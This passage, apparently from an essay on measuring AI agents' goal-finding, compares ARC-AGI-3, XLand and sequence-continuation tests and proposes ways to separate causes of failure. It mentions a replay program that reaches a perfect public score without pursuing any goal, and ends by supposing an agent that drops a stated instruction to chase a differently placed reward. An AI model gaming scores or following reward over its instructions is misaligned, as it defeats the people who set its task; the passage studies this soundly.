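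Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software around the model for the higher score. The 99.9% score does describe the two together, but the Provider Adapter helps the model keep track of what it has tried without specifying what counts as winning. Any agent that has to discover its goal by experiment needs to keep track of its attempts.

In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with game-specific software from researchers at Duke. On another game, it scored 0% with and without such software. The foundation concludes that this kind of software doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games. It also argues that the results rule out perception as the limiting factor, since the model could play well once it had the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead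 that perception, not planning, determines performance. The total score can't show which view is right, because an agent loses points in the same way whether it misreads the grid, guesses the wrong goal or plans badly.

The choice of games also affects whether a test measures an agent's ability to find goals. *Schema* (2026) evaluates an agent on the 25 public games, which have 183 levels. The other 110 games are not available for general academic use. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The program does not look for or respond to a goal, so it would fail if someone changed the win conditions. Replays don't work on the private games because players can't see those games in advance.

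A perfect score on the private games is strong evidence of environment breadth, at least among small games that people can solve. It is much weaker evidence of goal breadth, because the designers require each game to differ from the others but don't set out to test several win conditions in one world. An agent could also succeed partly because it guesses goals as people do, for instance by trying to make two similar shapes match. If the same game rewarded keeping those shapes apart, the agent might adapt quickly or persist with its first guess.

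The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can be given a new goal by instruction, because the instruction is always to win. People give these models new goals in words every day, so this gap in the test is no reason to think the models can't accept them.

### Tests that state the goal

In some tests, the agent knows its goal from the start. XLand, a set of simulated 3D worlds that DeepMind introduced in 2021, generates worlds and goals separately. The agent receives its goal as an input, such as holding a certain object or keeping another player in sight. A tester can therefore keep the terrain and change only the goal. The maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale.

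Another approach keeps one stated goal and varies the problem. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) asks language models to continue sequences. One begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia, and follows the pattern "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Hernández-Orallo measures a sequence's difficulty as the number of bits a language model needs to encode a description of the pattern, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to produce the answer. Using a language model as the reference machine gives short codes to ideas common in human culture.

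Across twelve language models, performance fell as this measure of difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The method could in principle also assign weights to goals. But the test has only one goal, to continue the sequence, so it measures how many patterns a model can recognise, not how many goals it can pursue.

| Test | Goal breadth | Environment breadth | Retargetability |
|---|---|---|---|
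| AIQ | Combined with environment breadth in one average | Combined with goal breadth | A positive score shows some response to rewards |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Not tested within a world | Many unfamiliar games | Not tested by instruction |
| Continuing sequences | One goal | Many patterns, but no world to act in | Not tested |
| Maze experiment | Many squares to reach, but one kind of goal | Many mazes | By instruction, between squares |
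| XLand | Many goals built from simple relations | Many generated worlds | By goal input, if the tester changes only the goal |

### How to separate the causes of failure

As with the lock, a tester could run the same game with and without its goal stated. Suppose two agents each win 30% of games when they have to discover the goal:

| Agent | Wins with the goal unstated | Wins with the goal stated | Main weakness |
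|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | Finding the goal |
| B | 30% | 35% | Achieving the goal |

The goal has to be worded so that it doesn't also reveal how the environment works. "Use the red key to open the door" reveals what the key does, whereas "get to the other side of the door" states only the goal. If the test counts actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, people also need to be told the goal, because it would probably make them faster too. Suppose the average falls from 20 actions to 10 for both people and the agent. The agent would appear twice as efficient as people if it were compared with the old baseline of 20, even though the two are equally efficient.

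To measure goal breadth, the tester could give each game several mutually exclusive win conditions. As with the four buildings, a high enough score would show that the agent responded to its goal, and comparing scores across games would show whether it did so in every game.

The tester could also state one goal and reward another. Suppose the prompt asks the agent to reach the blue room, but only the red room earns a reward. In this environment, Legg and Hutter's formula would give a higher score to an agent that switches to the red room after a few attempts than to one that keeps going to the blue room, even if the person who wrote the prompt wanted the agent to follow the instruction.
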